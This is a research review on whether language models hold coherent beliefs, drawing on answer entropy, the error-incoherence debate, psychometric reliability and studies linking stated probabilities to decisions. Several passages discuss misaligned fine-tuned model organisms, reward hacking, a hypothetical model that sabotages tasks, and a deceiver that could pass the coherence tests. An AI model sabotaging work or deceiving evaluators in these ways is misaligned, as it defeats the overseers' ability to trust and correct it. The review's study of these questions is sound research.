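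Graham and colleagues compared these models with versions of GPT-4.1 that had been *fine-tuned*, or trained further, on narrow sets of examples. Safety researchers call such models *model organisms* because they use them to study misbehaviour, much as medical researchers use mice. One was trained on programming answers that contained undisclosed security flaws, and another on answers that exploited a scoring rule instead of doing the task. Fine-tuning raised the average entropy by 0.10 to 0.85 nats. The insecure-code model averaged 0.89 nats, or about 2.4 effective positions per question. When asked 20 times to say who it was and describe itself, it gave five incompatible identities, while the original GPT-4.1 took the same position every time.

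These results matter because researchers usually describe a model organism by how often it gives misaligned answers (ones that express harmful aims or values), and that rate can't distinguish a stable goal from a mixture of positions. Suppose one model gives a harmful answer in all 20 samples on 70 of the 175 questions, and a harmless one in all 20 samples on the rest. A second model gives a harmful answer in 8 of 20 samples on every question. Both have a rate of 40%. The first model has an entropy of zero and might have a settled aim that affects only some questions, while the second has an entropy of 0.67 nats because its answers to every question are split almost evenly between two positions.

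Harmful answers can also contradict one another. When asked about goals its developers hadn't intended, the insecure-code model generated one answer in which its goal was to gain as much power as possible. In another, its goal was to make the world better, even if that meant breaking rules. Both answers might count as misaligned, even though they describe different goals.

Low entropy on each question doesn't establish a stable character either, because the judge never compares answers to different questions. One model was fine-tuned on harmless-looking personal facts that together fit Adolf Hitler, and earlier researchers described it as adopting a Hitler persona. Graham and colleagues found that it often identified itself as Hitler when asked "Who are you?", but was equally likely to say the user was Hitler when asked "Who am I?" If it had answered "Hitler" every time, its entropy would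 have been zero on both questions, even though nobody could sincerely give both answers in the same conversation.

### What made the fine-tunes inconsistent

Some of the inconsistency may come from fine-tuning damaging the models' general abilities. The insecure-code and scoring-rule models had the highest entropy, and they solved only 78% and 74% of school mathematics problems, respectively, compared with 94% for GPT-4.1. But most of the other fine-tuned models were more inconsistent than GPT-4.1 without any loss of accuracy.

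Adding more detailed reasoning to the training examples lowered the entropy of three models by 0.16 to 0.33 nats, but it remained well above that of the standard models. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary data worked better, returning two models trained on politically slanted economics answers to the original level, although two models are a small test. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect inside models. Narrow training left signs of its subject in their internal activity, and mixing in pretraining data mostly removed them. The narrowness of the data may therefore cause much of the inconsistency.

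Evidence from preferences supports the same conclusion. In *Your model organisms might be fried* (2026), the research group Arcadia Alignment reports that almost all the model organisms it tested had much less coherent fitted preferences than the models they came from. One critic thought this measure might reflect something real but found the group's other evidence of damage weak.

### How far the entropy scores can be trusted

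To check the judge, Graham and colleagues had it sort the same answers again in a different order. Its verdict on whether they contained more than one position was the same 92% of the time. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, matched the judge's verdicts equally often. The judge also sorted all 87 artificial sets correctly, including some in which only one of 20 answers took a different position. Grouping answers by the similarity of their text split 95% of the sets that the judge had split. This is weaker support, because that method found 6.3 groups per set on average and so would have split many sets anyway.

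They also tested whether irrelevant changes to the prompt affected the answers. They asked each of 20 questions, nearly all factual, in three ways, for example neutrally, with the offer of a tip and with a threat. Total entropy is then the average entropy within each version plus the entropy added by pooling the versions. This distinguishes the split system from the order-bound system in the bridge example. Both have a total entropy of 0.61 nats, but all of the split system's entropy occurs within a fixed prompt, while all of the order-bound system's comes from the change of order. In the fine-tuned models, most of the variation occurred within a fixed prompt. Every standard model took a single position on at least 17 of the 20 questions.

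A low score doesn't prove that a model is coherent. The questions were chosen so that contradictions would be hard to excuse, which leaves out most subjects on which a model might be inconsistent. Graham and colleagues acknowledge that their idea of where a model should be consistent largely matches what companies train chat models to do. This could favour the standard models, whose steady answers may reflect training on those subjects in particular. The questions weren't independently tested for ambiguity or indifference. Rare contradictions could also be missed, since a position taken in 1% of samples has an 82% chance of never appearing among 20.

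### Inconsistent errors

These results appear to conflict with an earlier study. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models that fail tend to fail in the same way each time, as they would if they pursued a wrong goal, or differently each time. As in the squared-error identity, they divided the error on each question into the error of the average answer (the squared bias) and the variance around that average. They defined *error-incoherence* as

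total variance / total error

where each total is a sum over all the questions. The result is 0 if a model always makes the same mistake and 1 if all its error comes from variance. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly in 24 of 30 samples. With 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the squared error is 0.20, the squared bias is (1 − 0.8)², or 0.04, and the variance is 0.16. The error-incoherence is 0.16/0.20, or 0.8.

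They took at least 30 samples per question or task from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions and programming tasks. Variance made up a larger share of the error on questions that led to longer reasoning. When they split each question's samples into a shorter and a longer half, variance also made up a larger share in the longer half, although the two halves were about equally accurate. Allowing the models more reasoning slightly reduced error-incoherence in all but Sonnet 4.

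The effect of model size was less clear. Among the Qwen3 models, error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions but tended to rise on the hardest ones. Larger Gemma 3 models were also more error-incoherent on the hardest questions, but larger Llama 3 models weren't. Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent. They take their results as some evidence that future AI failures will look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a goal nobody intended.

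### The objection to error-incoherence

This measure can rise just because a model becomes more accurate. On a yes-or-no question that a model answers correctly in a share p of samples, the squared error is 1 − p and the variance is p(1 − p). The error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error, which equals p, the model's accuracy.

Graham and colleagues identify a stronger version of the problem in the log-loss measure that Hägele and colleagues used for their main results. This measure averages the samples by multiplying their probabilities. A sample that is a single letter gives almost no probability to the other options, so the average puts nearly all its weight on the model's most common answer. If that answer is correct, the bias almost vanishes and the measure attributes all the error to variance. Graham and colleagues ran the original code on invented sets of nine answers to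 a question with three options. The table adds the entropy of each set.

| Correct answer A | Wrong answer B | Wrong answer C | Error-incoherence | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.997 | 1.06 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.940 | 1.10 |

A model that is right eight times out of nine gets the highest possible score, while one that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine scores 0.125. The two models are equally consistent in their answers, so their entropies are the same.

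Over many questions, error-incoherence on single-letter answers is roughly the number of samples that differ from the model's most common answer to the same question, divided by the number that are wrong. Suppose a small model answers one question correctly in 24 of 30 samples and gives the same wrong answer to another in all 30. Six samples differ from its most common answer and 36 are wrong, so it scores about 0.17. A larger model answers both questions correctly in 28 of 30 samples. Only 4 samples differ from its most common answer, but those are also its only errors, so it scores 1.

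Graham and colleagues then applied four other measures, including entropy and how often two samples disagreed, to the original data for Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3. On the hardest fifth of a set of general-knowledge questions, all four were lower for the largest model in each family than for the smallest. The largest models therefore contradicted themselves less, even where their error-incoherence was higher.

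The original researchers had already answered similar criticism in comments on *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case* (2026), a post on the online forum LessWrong. One of them agreed that "coherence" was a confusing name and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. Another replied that the measure concerns the kind of errors a model makes, separately from how many it makes.

That reply defends the high score of a model that is right eight times out of nine, since its mistakes are departures from what it usually does. But the score can't show that the mistakes serve no common aim. If a model sabotaged one task in nine, always in the same way, almost all of its error would still count as variance under the log-loss measure. In the same discussion, one of the researchers argued that a deceptive model would show up as bias because it would consistently cause a particular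 unwanted outcome. With single-letter answers, that is true only if the unwanted outcome is also the most common one.

The objection is weaker against the finding about reasoning length. Models make more errors on questions that lead to longer reasoning, which by itself would lower their error-incoherence. For error-incoherence to rise, departures from the usual answer must increase faster than errors. But this doesn't show that long reasoning causes the disagreement, because hard questions could cause both long reasoning and disagreement. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* also argues that the experiments don't establish the conclusion about reasoning. Comparing samples of the same question keeps difficulty constant, but a sample may run long because its reasoning has already gone wrong.

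### When every sample agrees

Unanimous samples don't always indicate a firm belief. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) selected 995 factual questions that Qwen3-30B had answered correctly in all 30 samples. When they then showed the model a conversation in which several other AI agents confidently gave the same wrong answer, its accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. For example, it had always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but switched to Jacob Palis when the other agents gave that name.

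Changing an answer under such pressure isn't necessarily incoherent. Suppose the model gives its answer a 95% chance of being right, or odds of 19 to 1. Five other agents independently name a rival answer, and each is twice as likely to name it if the rival is right as if the original is. Under Bayes's rule, each agent's answer doubles the odds on the rival. After all five, those odds are 32 to 19, and the original answer has a 37% chance of being right. A system that always gives the likelier answer would give the original in every sample before the conversation and the rival after it, so its unanimous samples would show which answer it favoured but not how strongly.

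Xu and colleagues propose that a robust belief should fit with the model's answers to related questions, or "neighbours". For Viana, these might concern other parts of his career. They score each fact by

S = p* × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

where p* is the share of samples that answer the main question correctly and p₁ to pₘ are the corresponding shares for its m neighbours. If the model always answers the main question correctly, and gets four neighbours right in 100%, 90%, 80% and 50% of samples, the score is 0.36^(1/4), or 0.77. If it never gets one of the neighbours right, the score is zero.

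They prepared 2,000 questions with about eight neighbours each. Among the questions that a model always answered correctly, they compared the highest-scoring 35% with the lowest-scoring 35%. The table gives the accuracy on each group after the model saw other agents either support a wrong answer or discuss true but distracting facts.

| Model | Lowest-scoring 35% | Highest-scoring 35% |
|---|---|---|
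| Qwen2.5-32B | 74.0% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 70.8% | 82.4% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 77.3% | 88.1% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 71.4% | 81.3% |

The neighbours provided information that repeating the main question couldn't, since the answers to it had all been almost perfectly consistent. For Qwen3-30B, the gap was wider between the lowest and highest 5% of questions, at 49.0% against 87.7%, but each group had only 36 questions. The advantage of high-scoring facts didn't shrink as model size increased from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Asking a model to reconsider its first answer usually helped it resist the pressure, while asking it to reason before answering sometimes made it less resistant.

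The size of the effect depends heavily on the set-up. When all the other agents gave the wrong answer in a later test, Qwen3-30B's accuracy was still 62% for low-scoring facts and 81% for high-scoring ones, compared with 33.8% in the first experiment. Accuracy also fell noticeably less when a single agent gave the correct answer.

It is also unclear whether connections between facts protect an answer. High-scoring facts tended to be better known and easier. Another model rated the facts' popularity on a ten-point scale, and the median was about 7 for high-scoring facts, compared with 4 for low-scoring ones. A model may keep its answer about a famous fact under pressure just because that fact appeared many times in its training data, and it would probably get the neighbouring facts right for the same reason. The score also measures whether the neighbouring answers are true, so a model with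 a false but perfectly coherent set of beliefs about Viana would score poorly.

Researchers can also make an answer more robust without teaching the model related facts. Xu and colleagues taught Qwen2.5-32B 100 facts it had not known, then trained it to keep giving the same answers when related or irrelevant text came first. Its accuracy under pressure averaged 60.6%, compared with 30.9% and 33.4% for two ordinary training methods. But this training rewarded the model for ignoring its context, and it could make a false answer just as robust.

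## Reliability, validity and the test of a single inferred belief

Psychologists had to interpret inconsistent answers long before language models produced them, because people who take the same questionnaire twice rarely answer it in exactly the same way. Their standard tool, *classical test theory*, treats an observed score X as the sum of a *true score* T and an error E:

X = T + E

The theory defines the true score, T, as the expected value of X, which is the average score the person would get over endless repetitions of the test, and E as the difference between X and T. T is therefore not necessarily the fact about the person that the psychologist wants to measure, though it is natural to read it that way. Anything that gives noisy answers has an average answer, so it also has a true score. In the bridge example, the steady, split and order-bound systems all have a true score of 0.7.

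People can't repeat a test endlessly, because they remember, learn and get tired. Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick, who gave classical test theory its standard form in 1968, therefore relied on a thought experiment, as Borsboom explains in *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement* (2003). An interviewer repeatedly asks a Mr. Brown whether he is in favour of the United Nations, brainwashing him after each answer so that he forgets the question. Mr. Brown is unsure, so his answers vary, and his true score is the share that are favourable.

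Researchers can give a language model the same prompt many times in separate calls. With enough samples, they can estimate the model's true score as precisely as they like, but this score is still only its average answer to that prompt.

### Reliable averages of unsteady answers

*Reliability* is the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from differences in true scores:

ρ = σ_T² / (σ_T² + σ_E²)

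Here σ_T² is the variance of the true scores and σ_E² is the variance of the errors. Reliability describes scores across many people or, for a single model, across many questions. Borsboom points out that reliability is zero for any one person, because that person's true score does not vary. The same holds for one model answering one question.

Averaging k answers to each question leaves the true scores as they were and divides the error variance by k. The reliability of the average is therefore

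ρ_k = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The *Spearman–Brown formula*, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910, gives the reliability of an average from the reliability of single answers and the number averaged. If single answers have a reliability of 0.2, averages of 30 answers have a reliability of 30 × 0.2 / (1 + 29 × 0.2), or about 0.88. Averages of a second set of 30 answers to each question would then correlate with the first averages at about 0.88.

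Suppose a model's true scores on a set of forecasting questions have a standard deviation of 0.10, and its single answers scatter around them with a standard deviation of 0.20. The reliability of a single answer is then 0.01/(0.01 + 0.04), or 0.2.

| Answers averaged | Reliability of the average | Scatter of the average | Scatter of a single answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
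| 30 | 0.88 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

The last column never changes, because collecting more answers doesn't change the model. If two questions have true scores that differ by 0.10 and the errors follow a bell curve, averages of 30 answers put the questions in the right order 97% of the time. Someone who asks each question once gets the right order only 64% of the time, however many answers the researchers collected. A reliable average therefore shows that the researchers have measured the average well, but not that the model answers steadily.

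### Epstein's reply to Mischel

Psychologists have already argued over whether averages can be evidence of a trait that single observations seem to contradict. In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Walter Mischel concluded that personality traits predicted behaviour poorly, because correlations between a trait measure and what people did in a particular situation rarely exceeded about 0.30. Seymour Epstein replied in "The Stability of Behavior" (1979) that a single act, like a single item on a test, consists mostly of error. He collected records of people's feelings and behaviour over many days. Single days usually correlated weakly with each other, but averages over many days correlated strongly. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts such a rise. If single days correlate at 0.2, averages over 14 days should correlate at 0.78.

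Mischel and Philip Peake answered in 1982 that Epstein had mostly shown stability over time, when the dispute was about consistency across situations. In their own data on college students' conscientiousness, averaging made each kind of behaviour look more stable over time, but correlations between different kinds, such as punctuality and neatness, stayed low. A student could be reliably punctual but reliably messy, and an average over both would describe neither habit.

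Repeating one prompt to a language model can show that its average answer is stable, which is the kind of evidence Epstein had. To claim that the model has a belief, we also need what Mischel and Peake asked for, evidence of consistency across different situations. A belief that a patient is probably ill should affect the probability the model states, the test it recommends and the bet it accepts, and many samples of the stated probability can't establish that it affects all three.

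### Borsboom's objection to true scores

Borsboom objects to treating the true score as a real attribute, even when reliability is high. The idea that errors average out comes from astronomy, where a planet has a position whether or not anyone measures it. Astronomers who average their measurements assume that the errors cancel, which would be false if the telescope were misaligned. Classical test theory instead defines the true score as the average, so the errors must cancel. No set of answers could show that the true score is wrong, which is why Borsboom calls the theory a tautology.

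Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004), in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, contrast this with models that contain a *latent variable*, an unobserved quantity that would explain how several observed answers vary together. In these models, the hypothesis that one attribute lies behind many different answers implies a pattern that the answers should form. In the Rasch model, the chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between a person's ability and a question's difficulty, so the questions should have the same order of difficulty for everyone. Real data can break this pattern, and researchers regularly reject such models because they fit badly. A good fit doesn't prove that the attribute exists, since each test checks all of a model's assumptions at once, but it does mean that the hypothesis has passed a test it could have failed.

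### Reliability without validity

*Validity* is the extent to which a score measures what researchers take it to measure. A score can be very reliable and have no validity. For example, a program might answer "yes" 55% of the time when a question has an even number of letters and 45% of the time when it has an odd number. If half of the questions are of each kind, a single answer has a reliability of 0.01. By the Spearman–Brown formula, averages of 1,000 answers have a reliability of 0.91. These averages would rank the questions in nearly the same way every time, but they would measure whether the number of letters is even or odd.

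Personality tests on language models show a milder version of this gap. In "The Personality Illusion" (2025), Pengrui Han and colleagues found that training a pretrained model to be an assistant made its questionnaire answers more stable. It also made the traits correlate with one another much as they do in people. Yet the scores did not reliably predict the models' behaviour on tasks such as tests of risk-taking. Assigning a persona changed the questionnaire answers in the intended direction but had little or no consistent effect on behaviour.

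Predicting answers of a different kind is therefore a stronger test than predicting more answers of the same kind. The letter-counting program would pass a test that used half of its answers to predict the other half, but it would fail one that used its forecasts to predict its bets, unless the bets also depended on the number of letters.

### Sixteen answers about each case

Smolin and Wilder built their study, released in September 2026, around such a test. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains. In the medical domain, the model reads the profile of a patient from a US national health survey, and the unknown is whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In the social domain, it reads part of a game of Werewolf, in which villagers try to identify the players who are secretly werewolves. The unknown is whether a particular player is a werewolf. In the scientific domain,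 the model reads the materials of a survey experiment and judges whether one condition produced a higher average result than the other.

For every case, the researchers sent each model 16 separate prompts at a temperature of 1. Three were for estimates of how likely the unknown was, given as a number, on a five-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and as a choice among five ranges. The other 13 were for decisions. One was a plain question, such as whether to screen the patient. The other 12 presented four trade-offs in three ways each. For one trade-off, a model might have to recommend screening if the probability of disease is at least 20%, decide whether to screen given that missing a sick patient is four times as bad as screening a healthy one, and accept or decline a bet that wins four points if the patient is sick and loses one point otherwise. Someone who only wants the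 best expected result should say "yes" to all three when the probability is above 20% and "no" when it is below.

Smolin and Wilder assumed that each case has one hidden number, z, between 0 and 1, which stands for the model's degree of belief. Stated probabilities scatter around z. Decisions follow the rule

log-odds of "yes" = β × (log-odds of z − log-odds of τ)

where τ is the degree of belief at which "yes" and "no" are equally likely, and β is how sharply the decision changes around that point. With τ at 20% and β at 2, a model says "yes" in 75% of samples when z is 30%, in half of them when z is 20%, and in 16% when z is 10%. The researchers required β to be positive, so a higher z can never make "yes" less likely. Without such restrictions, a single number could encode any pattern of answers, and a good fit would mean nothing.

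They estimated τ and β for every decision prompt on one set of cases, then made predictions for cases not used in the fit. For each new case, they inferred z from the model's three probability reports and used it to predict the model's 13 decisions. They also did the reverse, inferring z from the decisions to predict the reports. A habit such as always accepting bets couldn't help these predictions, because it would be the same in every case and so couldn't indicate which cases get a "yes".

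For highly capable models, the predictions had a *concordance* between 0.8 and 0.95. Concordance is the share of pairs of cases with different answers that the predictions put in the right order, and guessing would give 0.5. The predictions also explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the held-out answers (the R²). Weaker models did much worse, broadly in line with their general capability. In the weakest models, a higher z was only weakly associated with answering "yes", while the strongest came close to switching from "no" to "yes" at a fixed threshold.

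The researchers also tried giving each case two hidden numbers instead of one, and replacing the decision rule with a more flexible curve. Neither change noticeably improved the predictions. The single-number hypothesis therefore passed a test it could have failed, which is the kind of test Borsboom and Mellenbergh ask for with a latent variable.

### New framings, new domains and one stated probability

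This main test tolerates much inconsistency, because the researchers fitted each threshold to the model's behaviour. A model told to act at 20% could always act at 50% and still be easy to predict. Smolin and Wilder therefore ran a stricter version, using the thresholds in the prompts instead of fitted ones. They fitted the rule to two of the three ways of presenting a trade-off and predicted decisions in the third. They also fitted it to two domains and predicted decisions in the third, and then combined both changes.

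These predictions remained highly accurate for the most capable models, with an R² of roughly 0.6 to 0.8. Weaker models lost much more accuracy when the framing or the domain was new. Their thresholds also shifted with the presentation, and many needed a higher degree of belief to say "yes" when the prompt described a bet. Risk aversion could justify some of that caution. Among the three models examined in detail, GPT-5.6 Terra came closer to the thresholds in its instructions than Gemma 3 4B or Qwen3 32B. Smolin and Wilder suggest that weaker models may still have degrees of belief, but not ones that work directly as probabilities.

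They then checked how much of this predictive power they could get by asking the model once for a probability. They measured predictive performance by how far concordance exceeds 0.5, the level expected from guessing. For example, if all the other answers give a concordance of 0.90 and one stated probability gives 0.87, the stated probability recovers 0.37/0.40, or about 93%, of the predictive performance. One stated probability recovered more than 90% for the best models and considerably less for weaker ones.

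This result weakens the case for averaging as a way to uncover beliefs. Further answers add little where the evidence for a single degree of belief is strongest, because one direct question already measures it well. The inferred number is also a poorer guide to the model's behavior when single reports are poor measurements.

### Information missing from the stated probability

Yamin and colleagues, in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, set a stricter standard for a single stated probability. They ask whether any roughly rational agent could hold that probability as its belief and still make the same decisions as the language model. Smolin and Wilder take their model's conditions from this study, which Wilder also worked on.

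Yamin and colleagues assume nothing about what the agent values and allow some randomness in its choices, but they still impose two requirements. *Monotonicity* means that as the stated probability of a disease rises, the agent's choices shift towards actions that are better when the disease is present. *Sufficiency* means that once we know the stated probability, we learn nothing more from the decision about whether the patient is ill. A rational agent meets this second requirement because the patient's details can affect its decision about the illness only through its belief.

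Suppose a model states a 30% probability of disease for each of 100 patients, and 30 of them turn out to be ill, so its stated probabilities are perfectly calibrated. But in separate calls it diagnoses the disease in 40 of these patients, of whom 20 are ill, and rules it out in the other 60, of whom 10 are ill. The rate of illness is 50% in the first group and 17% in the second, so the model has used information that its stated probabilities left out. A rational agent that gave every patient a 30% chance of illness could have done this only by luck. Predicting illness from the stated probability alone gives a mean squared error of 0.21. Adding the decision lowers the error to 0.183, a reduction of 13%.

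The researchers tested GPT-5 with minimal and with high reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four kinds of diagnosis: structural heart disease, diabetes, and the causes of fever and of crying in children. They used 200 patients for each kind and repeated every request five times. The models could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision. Sufficiency failed in all 16 combinations of model and diagnosis. The table gives the average size of the failures, measured as in the example.

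| Model | Reduction in error from adding the decision | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 1.3% to 8.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | −4.8% to 15.1% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | −1.2% to 13.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 6.1% to 24.3% |

The results for monotonicity were better. In nine of the 16 combinations, choices moved steadily in the right direction as the stated probability rose. Six others were compatible with choices that never moved the wrong way. Only Llama 4 Scout on fever clearly violated the requirement. Yamin and colleagues conclude that the strongest models' reports are imperfect but useful summaries of what drives their decisions.

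Passing both tests would not prove that a model holds the belief it reports. A system that states random numbers and acts at random meets the sufficiency requirement, because its decisions carry no information about anything. A sophisticated enough deceiver could pass both tests. The tests also do not measure whether a model obeys the rules of probability. The researchers separately checked whether the models' probabilities satisfied the law of total probability, and the models that did well on decisions did not necessarily do well on this.

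A model with a coherent belief can also fail the sufficiency test if its reports are noisy. Suppose its degree of belief is 20% for some patients and 40% for others, but single reports scatter so much that it writes 30% for some patients in each group. If its decisions follow the underlying belief, they will contain information missing from the reports. The reports are then unreliable in the sense of classical test theory, and a better measurement would remove the failure.

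Smolin and Wilder ran a similar check using their inferred number instead of a single report. For highly capable models, the leftover connection between decisions and true outcomes averaged less than 5% relative to how common the outcome was. This supports the noise explanation, but not decisively, because they inferred the number from all 16 answers, including the decision they were checking, which makes the test easier to pass.

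### Bets against a model's own forecast

*Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, by Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), reports the most unfavourable results. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B. In their main experiment, they asked each model for the probability of events on the forecasting site Metaculus, using questions that opened after the models' training data ended. They then showed the model the market's probability for each event and asked it to bet.

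A model that gives an event a 60% chance should bet against it if the market price implies 70%, because "yes" costs more than it is worth at 60%. The market price is also evidence, so a sensible bettor might move from 60% to, say, 67%, and should then bet less, but still against the event. Pal and colleagues therefore checked whether each bet was on the side that the model's own probability favoured. No model in any version of the experiment bet on that side more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models often chose the other side in more than half of their bets.

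Random betting can't explain the result, because the bets followed some fairly stable rule, though one that did not match the probabilities. When the researchers changed the goal from maximizing expected winnings to maximizing their expected logarithm, which favours caution, the directions of a model's bets in the two versions correlated at about 0.85 to 0.90. Most of the models could also bet correctly on simple cases such as a fair coin. The models may have backed whatever outcome they thought likely and ignored the price. Such a model would bet on an event with a 60% chance even at a price of 70%.

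In a second experiment, the researchers showed models some of a patient's measurements, asked whether the patient had diabetes, revealed the remaining measurements and asked again. They also asked how likely the new measurements would be with and without diabetes, which let them calculate what the second answer should be under Bayes's rule. The models' second answers typically differed from the calculated figure by about 24 percentage points for Llama and about 50 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For every model except GPT-4o, the second answer predicted the real diagnosis less well than both the calculated figure and the first answer, which used less information. These probabilities came from one-letter answers given without reasoning. In Li and colleagues' tests, this method also made Qwen look less coherent than its stated probabilities did.

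A third experiment gave milder results. The researchers told a model that its answer was wrong and recorded whether it kept the answer. A consistent model should keep its confident answers more often than its doubtful ones. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means that confidence and persistence always rise together, GPT-4o averaged 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44.

Here the consistency score depended heavily on how the researchers measured confidence. On one set of short factual questions, Llama scored 0.64 when they used sample frequency and −0.89 when they used token probabilities, so the same behaviour looked either fairly consistent or almost perfectly backwards. Better calibration did not always go with better consistency. Stated probabilities had a much lower average calibration error than token probabilities (0.127 against 0.428), but also a lower average consistency score (0.36 against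 0.47).

Pal and colleagues accept that their measures may all fail to capture the belief a model acts on. They also think it plausible that a model has no fixed confidence behind its decisions, and they suspect that both explanations are partly right.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Models | Decisions | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smolin and Wilder | Nine, from Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra | Screening, votes, and bets with fixed payoffs | One inferred number predicts the other answers |
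| Yamin and colleagues | GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout | Diagnose, rule out or defer | The stated probability contains all the information behind the decision |
| Pal and colleagues | Seven, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Bets at a market price | The bet is on the side that the model's probability favours |

Some of the disagreement comes from using different standards, because the same model can meet one and fail another. Suppose a model always acts as if events were one and a half times as likely as it states. When it states 30%, it acts as if the chance were 45%. Its decisions still rank the cases correctly, and fitted thresholds would compensate for the difference, so Smolin and Wilder's main test would show high concordance. But at a market price of 40%, the model would bet on an event that it should bet against, given its stated probability. Its reports are therefore highly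 predictive of its decisions, even though they aren't the probabilities it acts on.

Differences between models explain some of the rest. Smolin and Wilder gave strong and weak models the same tasks, and the strong ones were clearly more coherent. In Yamin and colleagues' tests, Llama 4 Scout had the largest failures on average. Pal and colleagues used models older than the best ones in the other two studies. But the GPT models did especially badly in their betting experiment, so capability can't be the whole explanation.

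The tasks also differ. A bet that wins four points or loses one has the same threshold in every case, and Smolin and Wilder's prompts told the model to reason before answering. A market bet requires the model to compare its probability with a price that changes from question to question, then choose a side and an amount. A model might have a definite degree of belief and still do this badly, as many people would.

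Other studies give mixed evidence on whether models act on their confidence. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models' stated confidence is informative, but that they mostly fail to use it when deciding whether to answer. If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong one loses ten and declining scores zero, a model should answer only when it is at least 91% confident. The models kept answering even when the penalties were high, and would have scored better by following a rule based on their stated confidence.

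*Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025) is a pilot study in which models staked fictional coins on their judgments. Bets of at least 40,000 coins were right about 99% of the time, and tiny bets were much less reliable. But this compares the bets with the truth, not with the probabilities a model states elsewhere. A model could stake more on easier questions without its stakes matching those probabilities.

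The three main studies tested different models on different tasks, so their results can't show how much of the disagreement comes from the models and how much from the tasks. Running the market experiment on GPT-5.6 Terra would help. If the model bet on the side that its stated probability favours, the earlier failures were probably due to weaker models. If it didn't, the coherence that Smolin and Wilder found would be limited to decisions with simple, explicit thresholds.

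### Belief or shared knowledge of the case

Even in the most favourable results, the hidden number might describe the case more than the model. The 16 answers in Smolin and Wilder's main test come from separate calls, which share only the model's weights and the text about the case. Three unconnected programs could each read a patient's age and blood pressure, with one printing a probability, another recommending screening and the third accepting bets. If all three gave more positive outputs for older patients with high blood pressure, a single number per patient would predict those outputs well, even though the programs would share no belief.

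Robinson's formula for group and individual correlations shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that differences between cases account for 80% of the variation in both a model's reports and its decisions, and that the average report for each case correlates perfectly with the average decision. Even if reports and decisions are uncorrelated within each case, the overall correlation is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8.

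Dependence on the case isn't an objection in itself. A doctor's estimate and decision also vary together because both depend on the patient's symptoms, and nobody concludes that the doctor has no opinion. The unconnected programs would also need a lot in common to match the strongest models. If the screening program relied on age and the betting program on blood pressure, two hidden numbers should predict better than one, but in Smolin and Wilder's data they didn't. The programs would also have to apply thresholds stated in a form that nobody had fitted them to use. A general impression of how ill a patient looks wouldn't be enough, because a 20% threshold can be applied only to something that works like a probability.

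The number might be specific to one model, or it might reflect what any capable model would conclude from the same text. To find out, researchers could infer the number from one model's reports and use it to predict another model's decisions. If this worked as well as using the second model's own reports, the number would mostly capture common knowledge about such cases. The most informative cases would be those where the two models disagree or where one is consistently wrong.

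Another way to separate the two is to hold both the case and the model fixed. In Smolin and Wilder's branching experiment, answers that followed the same piece of reasoning generally predicted each other better than answers that followed different pieces of reasoning about the same case. Knowledge of the case can't explain that difference, because the case was identical.

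## What would hold the belief, and what counts as having one

If the same weights give different probabilities after different reasoning, it matters what "the model" refers to in the claim that the model has a belief. It could refer to the weights, an instance (each separate call creates a new one), or a persona, which may appear in many conversations or in only part of one. *The Artificial Self* includes all three among the coherent ways to draw an AI's boundary.

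### Weights, instances and threads

An average over separate samples describes how the weights respond to a prompt. When all the samples agree, as they would on the capital of France, the average also describes every instance. When they disagree, it may not describe any instance, as with the split system in the bridge example.

David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), argues that the things users talk to are tied to conversations. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) summarises his reasons. The weights don't change during a conversation, and they produce such different behaviour in different contexts that no single set of beliefs fits it all. The hardware doesn't fit either, because one conversation may run on servers in several cities while each server handles many conversations at once. Chalmers settles on the *thread* as the thing users talk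 to. A thread is a series of instances in which each takes over the conversation from the one before, and it can continue even if the provider switches to a different model halfway through.

Beckmann and Butlin think such a switch brings in a new mind, because of what an instance stores. For each token, the model computes lists of numbers that it can use when processing later tokens. In Llama 3 70B, a prediction made after 100 tokens uses 64,000 links to them, each carrying 128 numbers. The stored numbers can include something like a plan. When Claude had to write a line that rhymed with "grab it", its internal activity represented "rabbit" before it began the line. A different model that took over partway through would receive the words without the plan, and might end the line with "habit".

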